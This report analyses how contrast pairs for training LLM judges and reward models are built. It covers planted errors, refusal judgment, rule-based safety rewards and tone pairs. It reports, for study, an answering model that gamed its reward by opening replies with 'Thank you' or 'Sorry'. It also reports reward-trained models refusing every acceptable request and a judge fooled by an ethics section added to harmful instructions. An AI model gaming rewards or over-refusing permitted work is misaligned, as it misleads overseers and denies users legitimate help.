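Contrast pairs built from XSum can also have errors on the *chosen* side. Corruption is meant to start from a sound text, but Goyal and Durrett cite an estimate that 75 per cent of XSum's reference summaries contain unsupported material. Planting a swap in one of these summaries gives a pair in which both texts contain unsupported material, but only one contains the swap.

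The same thing can happen with chat answers. If the model that writes the ordinary answers tends to cite studies that don't exist, a damaged copy of its answer will usually contain the same false citation. Because both answers contain it, the judge learns nothing about it from the pair. So the errors a capable model makes on its own are the ones a damaged copy is most likely to keep.

### Features that the edits leave alone

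A judge that compares two answers gets no update on a feature that is the same in both. The effect is worse for a model like FactCC that labels one text at a time, because it can lose useful knowledge.

Suppose such a model has two features, each worth +1 or −1. One records whether a sentence agrees with the article, and the other whether it is plausible. Both weights start at 0.5, and the sigmoid of the total score is the probability that the sentence is sound. An original sentence has +1 on both features, so its score is 1 and its probability 0.73. Its label is "sound", so the update raises both weights by 0.27. The edited copy has a swapped number, so it has −1 on agreement but is still plausible. Its score is 0 and its probability 0.5. Its label is "faulty", so the update raises the agreement weight by 0.5 and lowers the plausibility weight by 0.5.

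| | Agreement with the article | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Change from the original sentence | +0.27 | +0.27 |
| Change from the edited copy | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Weights after both | 1.27 | 0.27 |

Plausibility is a real sign of quality, but its weight has nearly halved, and more such pairs would push it towards zero. The model is learning to treat implausible sentences as no more suspicious than plausible ones, because every edited sentence it saw was as plausible as its original. This might be one reason FactCC missed commonsense mistakes, although a lack of examples would also explain that. A judge that compares the two sentences would leave the plausibility weight at 0.5. The version of J1 that scores one answer at a time also avoids the problem, because Whitehouse and colleagues reward it for ranking two answers correctly.

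Experiments with edited training data have given mixed results. In natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, researchers have paid people to edit examples just enough to change the right answer. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) reports that adding edited examples helped models on text from other sources, but no more than adding a similar number of ordinary examples. Edited examples could also make models do worse on deliberately difficult tests.

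A test can make this kind of training look more effective than it is. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) compares people's edits with a language model's looser rewrites as extra training data for a model that labels film reviews positive or negative. The rewrites gave better results on most tests drawn from other sources. People's edits gave better results when the test also consisted of people's edits, and the paper suggests that the similarity between training and test data may be the reason.

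These experiments tested classifiers that choose from a short, fixed list of labels. Judges compare long answers and start from much more capable seed models, so the experiments are indirect evidence about them and a better guide to the direction of the risk than to its size. They also give a reason to distrust any score on a benchmark built the same way as the training pairs.

### ByteDance's choice of data

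At least one large developer has decided against planted errors for this reason. ByteDance Seed's *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that reads text, images and video. The team trained its reward model on both human comparisons and constructed ones, but avoided deliberately inserted errors because a reward model trained on them "tends to learn the inherent patterns between edited and original responses". In other words, the reward model learns what an edited answer looks like.

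The team cites three studies to support this but reports no experiment of its own. All three are about models that handle images: Amirloo and colleagues (2024) on alignment methods, Zichao Li and colleagues (2025) on spurious correlations in reward models, and Ye and colleagues (2025) on image captions. The decision is therefore good evidence of what a well-resourced team believed, but it adds no new measurement. The problem might also be worse with images, where a reward model can detect signs of editing in the text and ignore the picture.

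ByteDance collected mistakes instead of planting them, as Wang and colleagues did with GSM8K. Existing models checked several responses to each request against a known answer, and the team ranked correct, properly formatted responses first, wrong but properly formatted ones second, and wrong, badly formatted ones last. Every response was a model's own attempt at an answer, so there were no edits to detect.

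The team's human comparisons covered a much wider range of requests than these checkable ones. Annotators rated responses on a five-point scale and highlighted and explained problems such as invented details. This resembles the word-level labelling that Goyal and Durrett found most useful.

The altered-request method that supplied most of J1's pairs also leaves no marks of editing, since a model writes both answers from scratch. It could still leave subtler traces if altered requests tend to be stranger or simpler than real ones. These are also easy to check for. Without such traces, a judge that sees the two answers but not the request should do no better than chance, so any accuracy above 50 per cent would measure them.

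### J1 on subtle errors and strong models

Whitehouse and colleagues also tested J1 on three benchmarks relevant to real faults. RM-Bench has about 4,000 items and tests whether a judge notices subtle differences in content and ignores differences in style. JudgeBench has difficult pairs in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. The team used the 350 pairs in which GPT-4o wrote the answers, and counted a pair as correct only if the judge chose the right answer with the two presented in both orders. FollowBenchEval has 205 pairs and tests whether a judge can check detailed instructions, such as a one-sentence summary of fewer than 15 words that must contain a particular word.

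| Judge | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | FollowBenchEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B (seed) | 69.5 | 48.6 | 52.2 |
| R1-distilled Llama 70B (no judge training) | 80.8 | 46.0 | 54.6 |
| EvalPlanner 70B | 82.1 | 56.6 | 65.4 |
| J1 70B | 82.7 | 60.0 | 69.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (no judge training) | 88.6 | 68.9 | 71.7 |

J1's rise of 13.2 points on RM-Bench looks like strong evidence against the worry about constructed pairs, but it gives little evidence that contrast pairs taught J1 to see subtle errors. The R1-distilled model never trained on contrast pairs, yet it gained 11.3 points over the same seed, so practice in long reasoning gets almost the same result. If somebody planted RM-Bench's subtle faults, the benchmark could also inflate the score of a judge trained on constructed pairs, just as tests made of people's edits inflated the scores of the film-review models. Because J1 gained only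 about two points more than the R1-distilled model, a likeness between training pairs and test could explain at most about that much of its gain.

JudgeBench is more informative. As in PPE's correctness pairs, the same model wrote both answers in each pair. The R1-distilled model did slightly worse than the seed, while J1 gained 11.4 points, or about 40 of the 350 pairs. So J1 did learn something from its pairs that reasoning practice alone didn't provide.

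Part of what it learned may be consistency across answer orders, however. The 8-billion-parameter seed model picked the right answer 67.4 per cent of the time with the answers in one order and 42.3 per cent in the other, an average of 54.9. J1 8B, trained from that seed, scored 63.1 and 51.4, an average of 57.3. Average accuracy rose by only 2.4 points, while the share it got right in both orders rose by 9.7, from 32.3 to 42.0. Most of the small judge's apparent progress came from being less affected by the order of the answers.

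Whitehouse and colleagues don't give the 70-billion-parameter seed's accuracy in each order, so its average can only be estimated roughly. A judge that is right in both orders on a share *c* of pairs and changes its verdict with the order on a share *f* has an average accuracy of *c* + *f*/2. The seed's *c* was 48.6 per cent, so to match J1 70B's average of 70.8 per cent it would have to change its verdict on about 44 per cent of pairs. Even the 8-billion-parameter seed did so on only 37 per cent. The large J1 therefore probably does recognize more of GPT-4o's errors than its seed did, although the true gain is likely smaller than 11.4 points.

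The biggest gain was 17.1 points on FollowBenchEval, while the R1-distilled model gained only 2.4. This fits the idea that a judge learns to spot the kind of fault its training pairs contain. An answer to an altered request nearly always misses some detail of the original, so J1 practised checking answers against detailed instructions about 17,000 times. Saha and colleagues built both the benchmark and the training pairs, which is a reason for some caution about the size of the gain.

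These results show that a judge trained on constructed pairs can learn to catch errors nobody planted, if the pairs carry few signs of how they were made and include some real mistakes. They don't show what a judge would learn from damaged answers alone, because J1's pairs contain no damaged answers in the narrow sense.

### Rewarding the reason as well as the verdict

Another way to deal with a trace is to keep the pairs and check why the judge chose an answer. J1 earns the same reward for every correct verdict, whatever its reasoning. *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge that must list the differences between two answers and mark each as material or immaterial. The judge then turns the material differences into criteria and applies them to each answer before giving its verdict.

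A large model, Qwen3.5-397B, produced the training examples by carrying out these steps on about 109,000 existing preference pairs. It wrote the criteria without seeing the two answers, so that it couldn't invent criteria to justify a choice it had already made. An example was kept only if the final verdict matched the pair's existing label.

During reinforcement learning, a separate model compares the judge's list of differences and criteria with the reference list from the large model. An incorrect verdict scores zero. A correct verdict scores the share of the reference list that the judge found, so a judge that fully matches two of four reference items scores 0.5. Each statement can match only one item, and statements beyond the length of the reference list don't count. A judge that picks the right answer because of its length will therefore receive very little reward.

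The 8-billion-parameter version scored 76.1 on RM-Bench, against 74.4 for the best competing judge of that size in the comparison. The lead came from chat questions, where it scored 73.1 and the best competing judge 69.8. On mathematics it scored 75.9, well below a competitor's 86.4. This pattern fits a method that discourages superficial cues, because such cues matter more in chat than in a mathematical solution. But Chen and colleagues don't include the untrained seed model in this comparison, so we can't tell from the scores how much the training added. J1, a much larger model with 70 billion parameters, scored 82.7.

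The method also requires someone to decide in advance which differences are material. Chen and colleagues count a difference as material if it affects factual correctness, sound reasoning or an explicit requirement of the request. They treat length, decorative formatting and filler as immaterial unless the user asks for them. This rule keeps the judge from learning that shorter answers are worse, but it could also teach the judge to dismiss a sentence of sympathy as filler when it might make one answer better.

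### Subtle faults and gross ones

Obvious faults are easy to plant, but a capable seed model already detects most of them, so it soon learns little from pairs that contain them. It can learn more from subtle faults, but these are harder to plant realistically, and the usual ways of cleaning training data tend to remove them.

Chen and colleagues asked the judge for eight verdicts on each pair and kept those it got right two to six times for reinforcement learning. This concentrates training on difficult comparisons but, like Wang and colleagues' filter, drops the pairs the judge nearly always gets wrong.

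ByteDance Seed applied a similar filter one step later, when using its reward model to train Seed1.5-VL. The team sampled several responses to each request and discarded the request if the best response scored only slightly above the average. The aim was to keep requests on which the reward model could tell responses apart. But if the responses differ in a way too subtle for the reward model to detect, their scores will be close and the filter will discard the request, so the answering model gets no training on the requests where its faults are hardest to detect.

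The errors a judge needs to catch also change as models improve. Goyal and Durrett observed that invented facts, already rare in the CNN and Daily Mail summaries, were even rarer in summaries from newer systems such as PEGASUS. A fixed list of planted errors will therefore match the errors of older models better than those of current ones. Where a program or a known answer can check the output, a builder can avoid this by sampling mistakes from the model the judge will grade, and doing so again for each new model.

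Advice, essays and most conversation have no such check. A builder can still plant a wrong date in an essay, and the judge may learn to look for wrong dates. But a strong model's more typical fault might be citing a true and relevant fact that doesn't support the conclusion drawn from it. Unless somebody notices that kind of fault and works out how to plant it, the judge's ability to spot it will come mostly from its seed model.

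## Caution: judging when to refuse, warn or answer

Whether a refusal or a warning makes an answer better depends on the request. Refusing can be right for one request and useless for another in nearly the same words, so a builder who always puts the refusal in the rejected answer, or always strips the warning from it, will mislabel many pairs. By contrast, a builder who plants a wrong date in an essay knows which answer should lose, because the error makes the essay worse whoever asked for it.

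Self-Taught Evaluator gained 22 points on a test of refusals, although its training pairs were not designed to teach caution. This result is the hardest so far to reconcile with the idea that constructed pairs fail to teach some qualities.

### Three requests and two answers

Suppose a judge compares the same two answers for three different requests. Answer A explains how to pick a simple lock. Answer B declines to help open locks and suggests calling a locksmith.

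| Request | Better answer |
|---|---|
| "My neighbour is away. How do I get into her flat without her finding out?" | B |
| "I collect old padlocks and have lost the key to one. How can I open it?" | A |
| "How do I open a front door without the key? I need to get in tonight." | Depends on who is asking |

A builder can label the first two rows without asking anyone. The third request could come from a locked-out tenant or a burglar, and the wording doesn't show which. A better reply than A or B may be to suggest calling the landlord, or a locksmith who will check that the caller lives there, since that would help a tenant and give a burglar very little.

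The Bradley–Terry arithmetic shows what a judge learns from the two easy rows. Let *h* be how likely the judge thinks it is that a request is harmful, from 0 to 1. Score answer A as 0 and the refusal as

u·h − v·(1 − h)

where *u* is the credit for refusing a harmful request and *v* is the penalty for refusing a harmless one. Both start at 0 and the learning rate is 1. The first row (h = 1) raises u to 0.5, and the second (h = 0) raises v to 0.5. The judge now prefers the refusal whenever h is above 0.5.

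If the builder adds another harmful request like the first, u rises to about 0.88 while v stays at 0.5. The judge then prefers refusing when h exceeds 0.5/(0.88 + 0.5), or about 0.36. That threshold came from the proportion of harmful to harmless requests in the training data, and nobody chose it as the point at which a request deserves a refusal.

### What the Safety score measures

Wang and colleagues report that Self-Taught Evaluator, trained only on reasoning requests, improved its score on RewardBench's Safety category from 69.2 to 85.7 after one round of training and to 91.5 after five. One round on GSM8K math answers, which don't involve refusals, gave a score of 79.4.

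*Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced RewardBench, describes the 740 pairs in this category. In 490 of them the request is harmful, and a refusal or some other harmless answer should win. Many of the losing answers to these requests came from an "uncensored" open model, which its makers had tuned not to refuse. The other 250 requests are harmless but contain alarming words, as in "How can I kill a Python process?", and a refusal should lose. They come from XSTest, a 2023 test set that also supplied 154 of the harmful requests. If no model had refused a harmless request, the team used the sentence "Sorry, but I can't assist with that" as the losing answer.

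So the category tests the two easy rows of the lock example. A judge that always preferred the refusal would get 490 of the 740 pairs right, or 66 per cent, but its published score would probably be higher. Lambert and colleagues report eight reward models' results on each group of pairs. These results reproduce all eight published Safety averages only if the weights of two groups are swapped, so that the 250 harmless XSTest requests count as 154 and the 154 harmful ones count as 250. With those weights, always preferring the refusal would score 79.2 per cent.

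The swap probably affects Self-Taught Evaluator too, because Wang and colleagues used the leaderboard's standard protocol and their seed model's scores match those in the RewardBench paper exactly. They publish only the combined Safety score, so the last column below gives each judge's minimum possible score on the harmless requests, calculated by assuming it got every harmful request right.

| Training data | Safety score | Lowest possible accuracy on harmless requests |
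|---|---|---|
| None (seed) | 69.2 | 0% |
| Mathematics answers, one round | 79.4 | 1% |
| Altered reasoning requests, one round | 84.2 | 24% |
| Altered coding requests, one round | 85.3 | 29% |
| Human harmlessness labels, one round | 87.0 | 38% |
| Altered reasoning requests, five rounds | 91.5 | 59% |

If the scores weight each group by its real size instead, the minimum is 39 per cent for the mathematics judge and 75 per cent for the five-round judge.

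The mathematics judge scored almost exactly the same as always choosing the refusal would, so its ten-point gain could reflect only a stronger preference for refusals. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat, one of the eight models, had such a preference. It scored 76.3 overall but chose correctly on only 41.6 per cent of the harmless XSTest requests. UltraRM-13b had the opposite bias, choosing correctly on 94.8 per cent of the harmless requests but preferring the refusal for only 18 per cent of the dangerous ones.

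A preference for refusals can't explain the score of 91.5, though. Even at the minimum, the five-round judge was right on every harmful request and on 59 per cent of the harmless ones, so it could tell many of them apart.

Much of this ability probably came from the seed model. Every kind of judge training that Wang and colleagues tried raised the Safety score. One round of training on HelpSteer2's general ratings gave a score of 88.8, higher than one round on human harmlessness labels. The seed model had presumably already learned that a Python process is a computer program, and training it to compare answers may have led it to use that knowledge.

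The gain also depended on which model wrote the judgments. The score after one round was 85.7 when Mixtral wrote both the answers and the judgments, but only 72.8 when Llama judged the same kind of Mixtral answers. When Llama judged its own answers, the score was 85.0. If labels alone were teaching the judge about caution, the first two scores should be closer.

Some pairs may have taught the judge caution by accident. If Mixtral declined a WildChat request, its refusal became the chosen answer and a competent answer to a different request became the rejected one. Wang and colleagues don't report how many such pairs there were. Such pairs can't explain the mathematics result, since GSM8K problems give a model no reason to refuse.

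Training on contrast pairs without any safety labels improved the judge's handling of plain refusals and plain compliance, so the claim that such pairs add nothing fails the test proposed at the start. But RewardBench has no pairs like the third lock request, for which the right amount of caution is in dispute. In its pairs, a partial refusal can be the losing answer to a harmless XSTest request and the winning answer to a harmful one, so a judge can score well without deciding how much caution an answer needs.

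Later tests have kept this design. *RM-Bench* (2024) pairs refusals with detailed answers and takes its harmful answers from another uncensored model. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) also gives its judges a separate grading rubric for each kind of Safety pair. The rubric for dangerous requests states that refusing is the correct behaviour, then lists the marks of a good refusal, such as brevity, politeness and a short reason. The judge only has to find the better refusal, because someone has already decided that the request should be refused.

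### Writing the policy first

OpenAI deliberately did not leave that decision to the judge. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) starts from a written policy that sorts requests into categories and assigns each category one of three responses. The model should comply with a request for a story in which a character commits suicide. It should give a "soft refusal" to someone who expresses a wish to die, acknowledging their distress but declining to describe methods. It should give a "hard refusal" to a request for malware, with a short apology and a statement that it can't help.

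The team then broke the policy into *propositions*, which are yes-or-no statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology", "expresses an unambiguous statement of inability to comply" and "contains judgmental language". For a request that deserves a hard refusal, a refusal that does not judge the user ranks first, a judgmental refusal ranks lower, and an answer that complies ranks last.

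These rankings let the team build its own comparisons. For each of about 6,700 requests, it prompted a model, trained only to be helpful, to write four answers. For a hard-refusal request, the model wrote one ideal refusal, two refusals with randomly chosen faults, and one answer containing the forbidden material. The team checked automatically that each answer had the intended traits, and sampled again if it didn't.

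A *grader*, another language model, estimates the probability that each proposition is true of an answer. The reward for an answer is then

total reward = helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

where the helpfulness score comes from an ordinary reward model, each φ is mostly a probability from the grader, and each *w* is a weight. To fit the weights, the team took every pair in which the policy ranked one answer above the other and minimized

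max(0, 1 + reward of the worse answer − reward of the better answer)

This loss is zero once the better answer leads by at least 1. Each type of response has only about 20 weights, so fitting takes a few minutes on a laptop, and about 300 requests per category are enough.

The researchers labelled the propositions in 518 answers by hand, far less data than usual, and used the labels to refine the grader's prompts. The largest grader was right on 93.6 per cent of propositions and the smallest on 43.8 per cent, so the method needs a capable grader.

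Mu and colleagues also found a gap in their helpfulness reward model, which had been trained on human comparisons that included no unsafe requests. On requests that called for a hard refusal, its scores did not separate ideal refusals from judgmental ones, or either of these from forbidden content. Adding the rule-based part put the three in the right order. The RewardBench results had suggested that caution can improve without any safety data, but this reward model learned almost nothing usable about refusals from helpfulness data alone. The two results are compatible if Self-Taught Evaluator, which reasons in words before its verdict, could draw on its seed model's knowledge in a way that this reward model could not.

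### Comparison with human feedback

For comparison, annotators who had worked with similar policies for months rated four answers to each request from 1 to 7. The team trained a second reward model on these ratings and the helpfulness data. It then trained a chat model with each kind of reward, and its own researchers graded the models' answers without knowing which model had written which.

| Training signal | Answers free of forbidden content | Acceptable requests not refused | F1 score |
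|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6 | 98.1 | 95.8 |
| With human safety ratings | 100.0 | 84.7 | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3 | 97.0 | 97.1 |

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the other two columns, so a model can't score well by always refusing or always complying. The rule-based model's lead over the model trained on human ratings is large, but its lead over the helpfulness-only model is only 1.3 points, with standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8. The graders also knew the policy very well. The experiment shows that rules reproduce a written policy better than a modest set of human ratings does, but it provides little evidence about whether the policy is wise.

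The first chat model trained on the human ratings refused every acceptable request in the evaluation set. Only a third of the acceptable requests in the training data had a refusal among the low-rated answers, so the reward model was trained on three times as many good refusals as bad ones. This imbalance set the threshold for refusing, as in the lock example, even though safety data made up only about 1 per cent of the reward model's training comparisons.

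Mu and colleagues fixed this with contrast pairs. For every acceptable request, they replaced one of the weaker answers with a refusal drawn from a list of about 50. The label was reliable because the request was already classed as acceptable under the policy. A builder can make pairs for any degree of caution in the same way, once somebody has written down which degree is right.

Mu and colleagues assume that "relevant stakeholders" have already deliberated and produced the policy, and call its design out of scope. Even with the policy written, human and automatic labels for the training requests sometimes differed. They matched for 85 per cent of the requests automatically labelled as acceptable, 90 per cent of those labelled for hard refusal and 96 per cent of those labelled for soft refusal. The disagreement is about which category a request belongs in, and a request is borderline when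 its category is unclear.

Another developer can also write a different policy. The *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025) describes RefusalBench, a set of 166 prompts in 32 categories that leading models typically refuse. Refusing lowers a model's score in 29 of the categories and raises it in the other three: suicide and self-harm, exploitation and human trafficking, and "minor specific harm". Hermes 4 scored 57.1 when it reasoned before answering, and GPT-5 scored 11.3. Under a stricter policy, many of the refusals that lowered GPT-5's score could raise it. A judge trained on pairs from either policy would learn to separate acceptable from unacceptable answers as that policy does.

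### Recognizing refusals and judging them

Most recent research that tests judges on caution measures whether they can recognize a refusal, and they usually can. In *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026), two judge models and an expert annotator labelled 1,540 answers as refusing or fulfilling a request. Both judges agreed closely with the annotator, with a Cohen's kappa above 0.89 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

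Judges are less reliable when refusals are less explicit. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, acting as judge, frequently missed implicit refusals, and the researchers had to use a different prompt for two of their topics. *PowerBench* (2026), a test of how models handle requests that would shift power, compares two judges on 2,880 answers. They disagreed on only 151, but in 133 of those only the main judge labeled the answer a refusal. This imbalance suggests that the judges have different thresholds for what counts as a refusal. The difference would matter little in a count of plain refusals, but it could change a comparison between models that often give partial answers.

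Signs of caution can also mislead a judge about what an answer contains. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a Telugu request for ways to run a deepfake advertising campaign using a brand's spokesperson without permission. One model gave step-by-step instructions and added a short section on ethics, and the judge accepted the answer because of that section. This is a single example, but an earlier refusal test, *SORRY-Bench* (2024), already guarded against the same mistake. Its prompt instructs the judge to ignore ethical disclaimers and statements of refusal and to check whether the user gets substantial help.

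If contrast pairs are made by removing warnings from good answers, only the chosen answer in each pair has a warning. A judge trained on these pairs could earn its reward by preferring whichever answer has a warning, however harmful the rest of that answer is.

### Where partial answers fall

A hedged answer, or one that declines part of a request and helps with the rest, can be better than both a refusal and full compliance. Current judge prompts handle such answers inconsistently:

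- *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026) uses an XSTest prompt with three classes (full compliance, partial refusal and full refusal) and counts only full compliance as the desired outcome. An answer can earn that label "regardless of how accurate or relevant the answer is".
- *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) prints a case in which a model declined to write a tweet mocking people for their appearance and offered to write a respectful one. The judge labelled it a refusal, the same label as for a bare "Sorry, I can't help with that."
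- *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) has a five-point scale for the severity of refusals. Level 2 covers answers that hedge, answers that leave out key details, and answers that decline the exact request but offer a useful alternative.

These labels suit XSTest's harmless requests, where any holding back is a fault. But on the third lock request, "partial refusal" would not show whether the answer held back too much, too little or the right amount.

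The training method in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* makes the omission easier to see. For harmless requests, the reward is the average of a Skywork reward model's helpfulness score and GPT-5-mini's verdict on whether the answer is a refusal. The request's category determines whether that verdict counts against the answer, and the judge isn't instructed to consider whether refusing was justified.

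*WildReward* (2026) describes a reward model built from users' reactions to answers. A judge first checks whether the model refused, then whether the request was harmful or sensitive, and sorts refusals into correct and false ones. This keeps justified refusals from being penalized because they annoyed the user. But the second check allows only two answers. Self-harm and sexual content are on the list of harmful or sensitive topics, while creative writing is on the safe list, so the instructions don't make clear how to classify a novelist's request for a scene about self-harm. OpenAI's example policy would allow such a scene.

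*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) cites several user studies in which people generally preferred refusals with explanations and alternatives to bare denials. A judge can be taught to describe such differences. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), GPT-5.5 classified the reasons and wording in 3,200 responses using a human-written codebook and 25 worked examples, and its agreement with human labels was moderate to high. Most of the models studied gave ethical reasons that shifted the blame onto the user. A builder could use such a codebook to make pairs that differ only in whether the refusal blames the user, much as Mu and colleagues made judgmental refusals.

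A direct test of judgment on borderline requests would need several answers to each request, ranked by people. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) supplies part of this. It includes 300 requests at five levels of harm, 100 of them borderline, and sorts answers into full refusal, partial refusal, partial compliance and full compliance. But it was designed to test whether models can predict their own refusals, and its main analysis merges the four classes into two. If people ranked the answers to the 100 borderline requests, researchers could compare a judge with its seed on such cases, which RewardBench doesn't allow.

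### Safe completions

OpenAI has since changed what it rewards. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a method that bases the reward on the model's answer rather than on whether the request deserves a refusal. The reward penalizes unsafe content in proportion to its severity. It also credits the model for helping the user, either directly by doing what they asked or indirectly, such as by suggesting a safe alternative.

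For the third lock request, the reward no longer depends on guessing whether the user is a tenant or a burglar. Lock-picking instructions would lose some reward because they could cause harm, and a bare refusal would earn little for helpfulness. Suggesting the landlord or a locksmith could earn more than either, because it would help the tenant with almost no risk.

OpenAI reports that GPT-5, trained this way, was safer than its earlier model o3 on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and that its remaining failures were less severe. Human and automated evaluations also favoured models trained this way over models trained to refuse. These are OpenAI's results for its own answering models, and they don't measure how well the reward scores individual answers. Comparing GPT-5 with o3 also can't isolate the method's effect, because the two differ in more than their safety training,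 although OpenAI also ran controlled experiments.

The method makes constructed pairs more useful for borderline requests, because a builder can compare the safe alternative with both the refusal and the full instructions. It also makes caution depend on the scale of severity, so somebody still has to decide how much harm a lock-picking guide could do and how much help would outweigh it. If the pairs always rank the safe alternative above both extremes, a judge could learn to prefer it even for the padlock collector, who only wanted to know how to open the lock.

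## Tone: building pairs from named qualities such as warmth

The right tone depends on the request, much as the right amount of caution does, but tone is far easier to vary. A language model can write a warm answer or a cold one when asked, so a builder can name a quality, ask for one answer that has it and another that lacks it, and label the pair accordingly. Two methods from 2023 and 2024 build pairs this way. They largely solve the lack of variation for any quality somebody can name, so the claim that tone can't be constructed is wrong as it stands. The labels are still a problem, because always choosing the warm answer treats warmer as better for every request.

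### Prompting one model in two directions

Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023), in *RLCD*, set out to improve on reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). That method samples two answers to the same prompt and has a language model pick the better one. The two answers are often so similar in quality that the picks are unreliable. RLCD makes the answers differ on purpose:

1. Take a conversation that ends where the assistant should reply, and make two copies of it.
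2. Just before the reply, insert a short description in parentheses, such as "thoughtful response" in one copy and "thoughtless response" in the other.
3. Have the same model continue both copies, and label the continuation of the positive copy as chosen without checking it.
4. Train a reward model on the pairs, then use its scores to train an answering model by reinforcement learning.

For harmlessness, the team wrote 16 pairs of descriptions and drew one at random for each conversation. One pair contrasts "a very kind person" with "a really evil person". The team also attached the opposite description to the assistant's earlier turns, which sharpened the contrast. They otherwise kept the wording of the two copies as close as possible, so that the answers would differ mainly in the named quality.

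The answering model was LLaMA-7B, a small Meta model without instruction training. When LLaMA-7B also wrote the pairs, people preferred the model trained on them to an RLAIF model by 5.88 to 3.12 for helpfulness, on a scale where the two scores add up to 9. When the larger LLaMA-30B wrote the pairs, the lead shrank to 4.51 to 4.49. The team also had the model that wrote each pair relabel it. With LLaMA-7B, GPT-4 preferred the model trained on the original labels in 86.3 per cent of helpfulness comparisons. With LLaMA-30B, relabelling did slightly better for helpfulness and clearly better for story outlines. Labelling by prompt therefore helps mainly when the available judge is weak.

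The reward models learned less than these comparisons suggest. Yang and colleagues tested them on 2,000 pairs that people had labelled. On helpfulness, their choices matched the labels 64.4 per cent of the time when the 7-billion-parameter model wrote the pairs and 66.7 per cent when the larger one did. On harmlessness, where the descriptions included kind and evil, they matched only 52.4 and 55.9 per cent of the time, though this still beat RLAIF. Learning to tell a kind person from an evil one is probably poor preparation for comparing two ordinary answers.

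Yang and colleagues also found a tone problem while choosing the descriptions. Early versions mentioned politeness more often, and the answering model soon learned to raise its reward by opening most replies with "Thank you" or "Sorry", so the team removed many of the mentions. The pairs taught the reward model something about politeness, but it rewarded polite openings whether or not the conversation called for them. This resembles the model that put a heading on nearly every word after training on pairs that contrasted three headings with two.

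*Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) also points out that the positive prompt doesn't guarantee the better answer, because models sometimes misunderstand instructions and sampling is random. Its method has the model score both answers afterwards, which brings back some of the dependence on a judge that RLCD had avoided.

### Choosing the label before writing the second answer

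RLCD's descriptions usually concern one quality at a time, while *RMBoost* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) aims for pairs that differ in several. The method first samples one answer to the request, then fixes a label, either "more preferred" or "less preferred", for a second answer that hasn't been written yet. The model receives the request, the first answer, the label and a list of aspects. It picks a few aspects and writes a second answer that is better or worse in those respects, such as a summary with worse coverage and accuracy. Optionally, a language model then compares the two answers, and the builder drops any pair where its verdict contradicts the label.

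Choosing the label before writing the second answer can also produce preferred answers that are better than the model's ordinary one. When the label is "more preferred", the first answer becomes the rejected one, and the model has to write a better one. How much better it can be depends on how well the model can improve an answer when told what to change.

Shen and colleagues tested reward models on three datasets: long answers to questions, general requests (Ultra Feedback), and summaries of Reddit posts. The table gives the accuracy of a reward model that started from Gemini-Nano-1, a small Google model.

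| Training pairs | Question answering | General requests | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dataset's own labels | 63.7 | 79.7 | 74.6 |
| RLCD pairs only | 60.2 | 73.4 | 70.7 |
| RMBoost pairs only | 61.3 | 74.6 | 71.5 |
| The dataset's own labels and RMBoost pairs | 68.0 | 90.2 | 77.3 |

RMBoost's lead over RLCD is about a point here. With Gemini-Nano-2 as the starting model, RLCD pairs alone did slightly better than RMBoost pairs alone on all three datasets. Still, the list of aspects seems to matter. With the dataset's own labels included, replacing the list with general words such as "good response" and "bad response" lowered question-answering accuracy from 68.0 to 63.7, the same as using those labels alone.

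For question answering, the list contained relevance and coherence, factual faithfulness, and completeness. A builder could add warmth with one sentence. But Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the people writing the instructions know every criterion in advance, so a quality nobody lists will vary only by accident. Gains on Ultra Feedback were also uneven across aspects. Honesty improved most, by 1.67 rating points. The aspect closest to tone, "verbalized calibration" (roughly, how well an answer's wording conveys the right degree of confidence), improved by only 0.12.

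The optional check creates a further problem for tone. It removed about 25 per cent of RMBoost's pairs, compared with less than 5 per cent of RLCD's. For factual faithfulness, the check probably removes failed attempts to make an answer worse. For tone, if the builder labelled a blunt answer as better because the user wanted one, a checking model that generally scores warm answers higher could discard the pair. The remaining pairs would then reflect the checking model's general preference for warmth.

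### A grieving user and a code review

Suppose one user writes, "My dog died this morning and I keep listening for her at the door." A warm answer offers sympathy and mentions that many people hear a lost pet for weeks. A brisk answer says the experience is common and usually fades. Most people would choose the warm one. Another user pastes in a function and writes, "Review this. Be blunt, I don't need encouragement." A warm answer praises the effort before mentioning that the loop reads past the end of a list, and a blunt one starts with the loop. Both mention the same bug, but the user asked for bluntness.

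The toy judge from the start of this report now has two features. *Warmth* is 1 for a warm answer and 0 otherwise. *Match* is 1 if the answer's tone suits the request and 0 otherwise. Both weights start at 0 and the learning rate is 1. The judge trains on the grief pair, with the warm answer chosen, and then on the code pair.

| | Warmth | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0 | 0 |
| After the grief pair | 0.5 | 0.5 |
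| After the code pair, if the warm answer is chosen | 1.0 | 0 |
| After the code pair, if the blunt answer is chosen | 0 | 1.0 |

The grief pair alone doesn't show whether the answer won because it was warm or because it suited the request. The label on the code pair settles which of these the judge learns. If the builder always chooses the warm answer, the judge learns to reward warmth everywhere, whether or not it suits the request. If the builder instead chooses the answer that suits the request, the judge learns to reward that fit and stays neutral about warmth itself.

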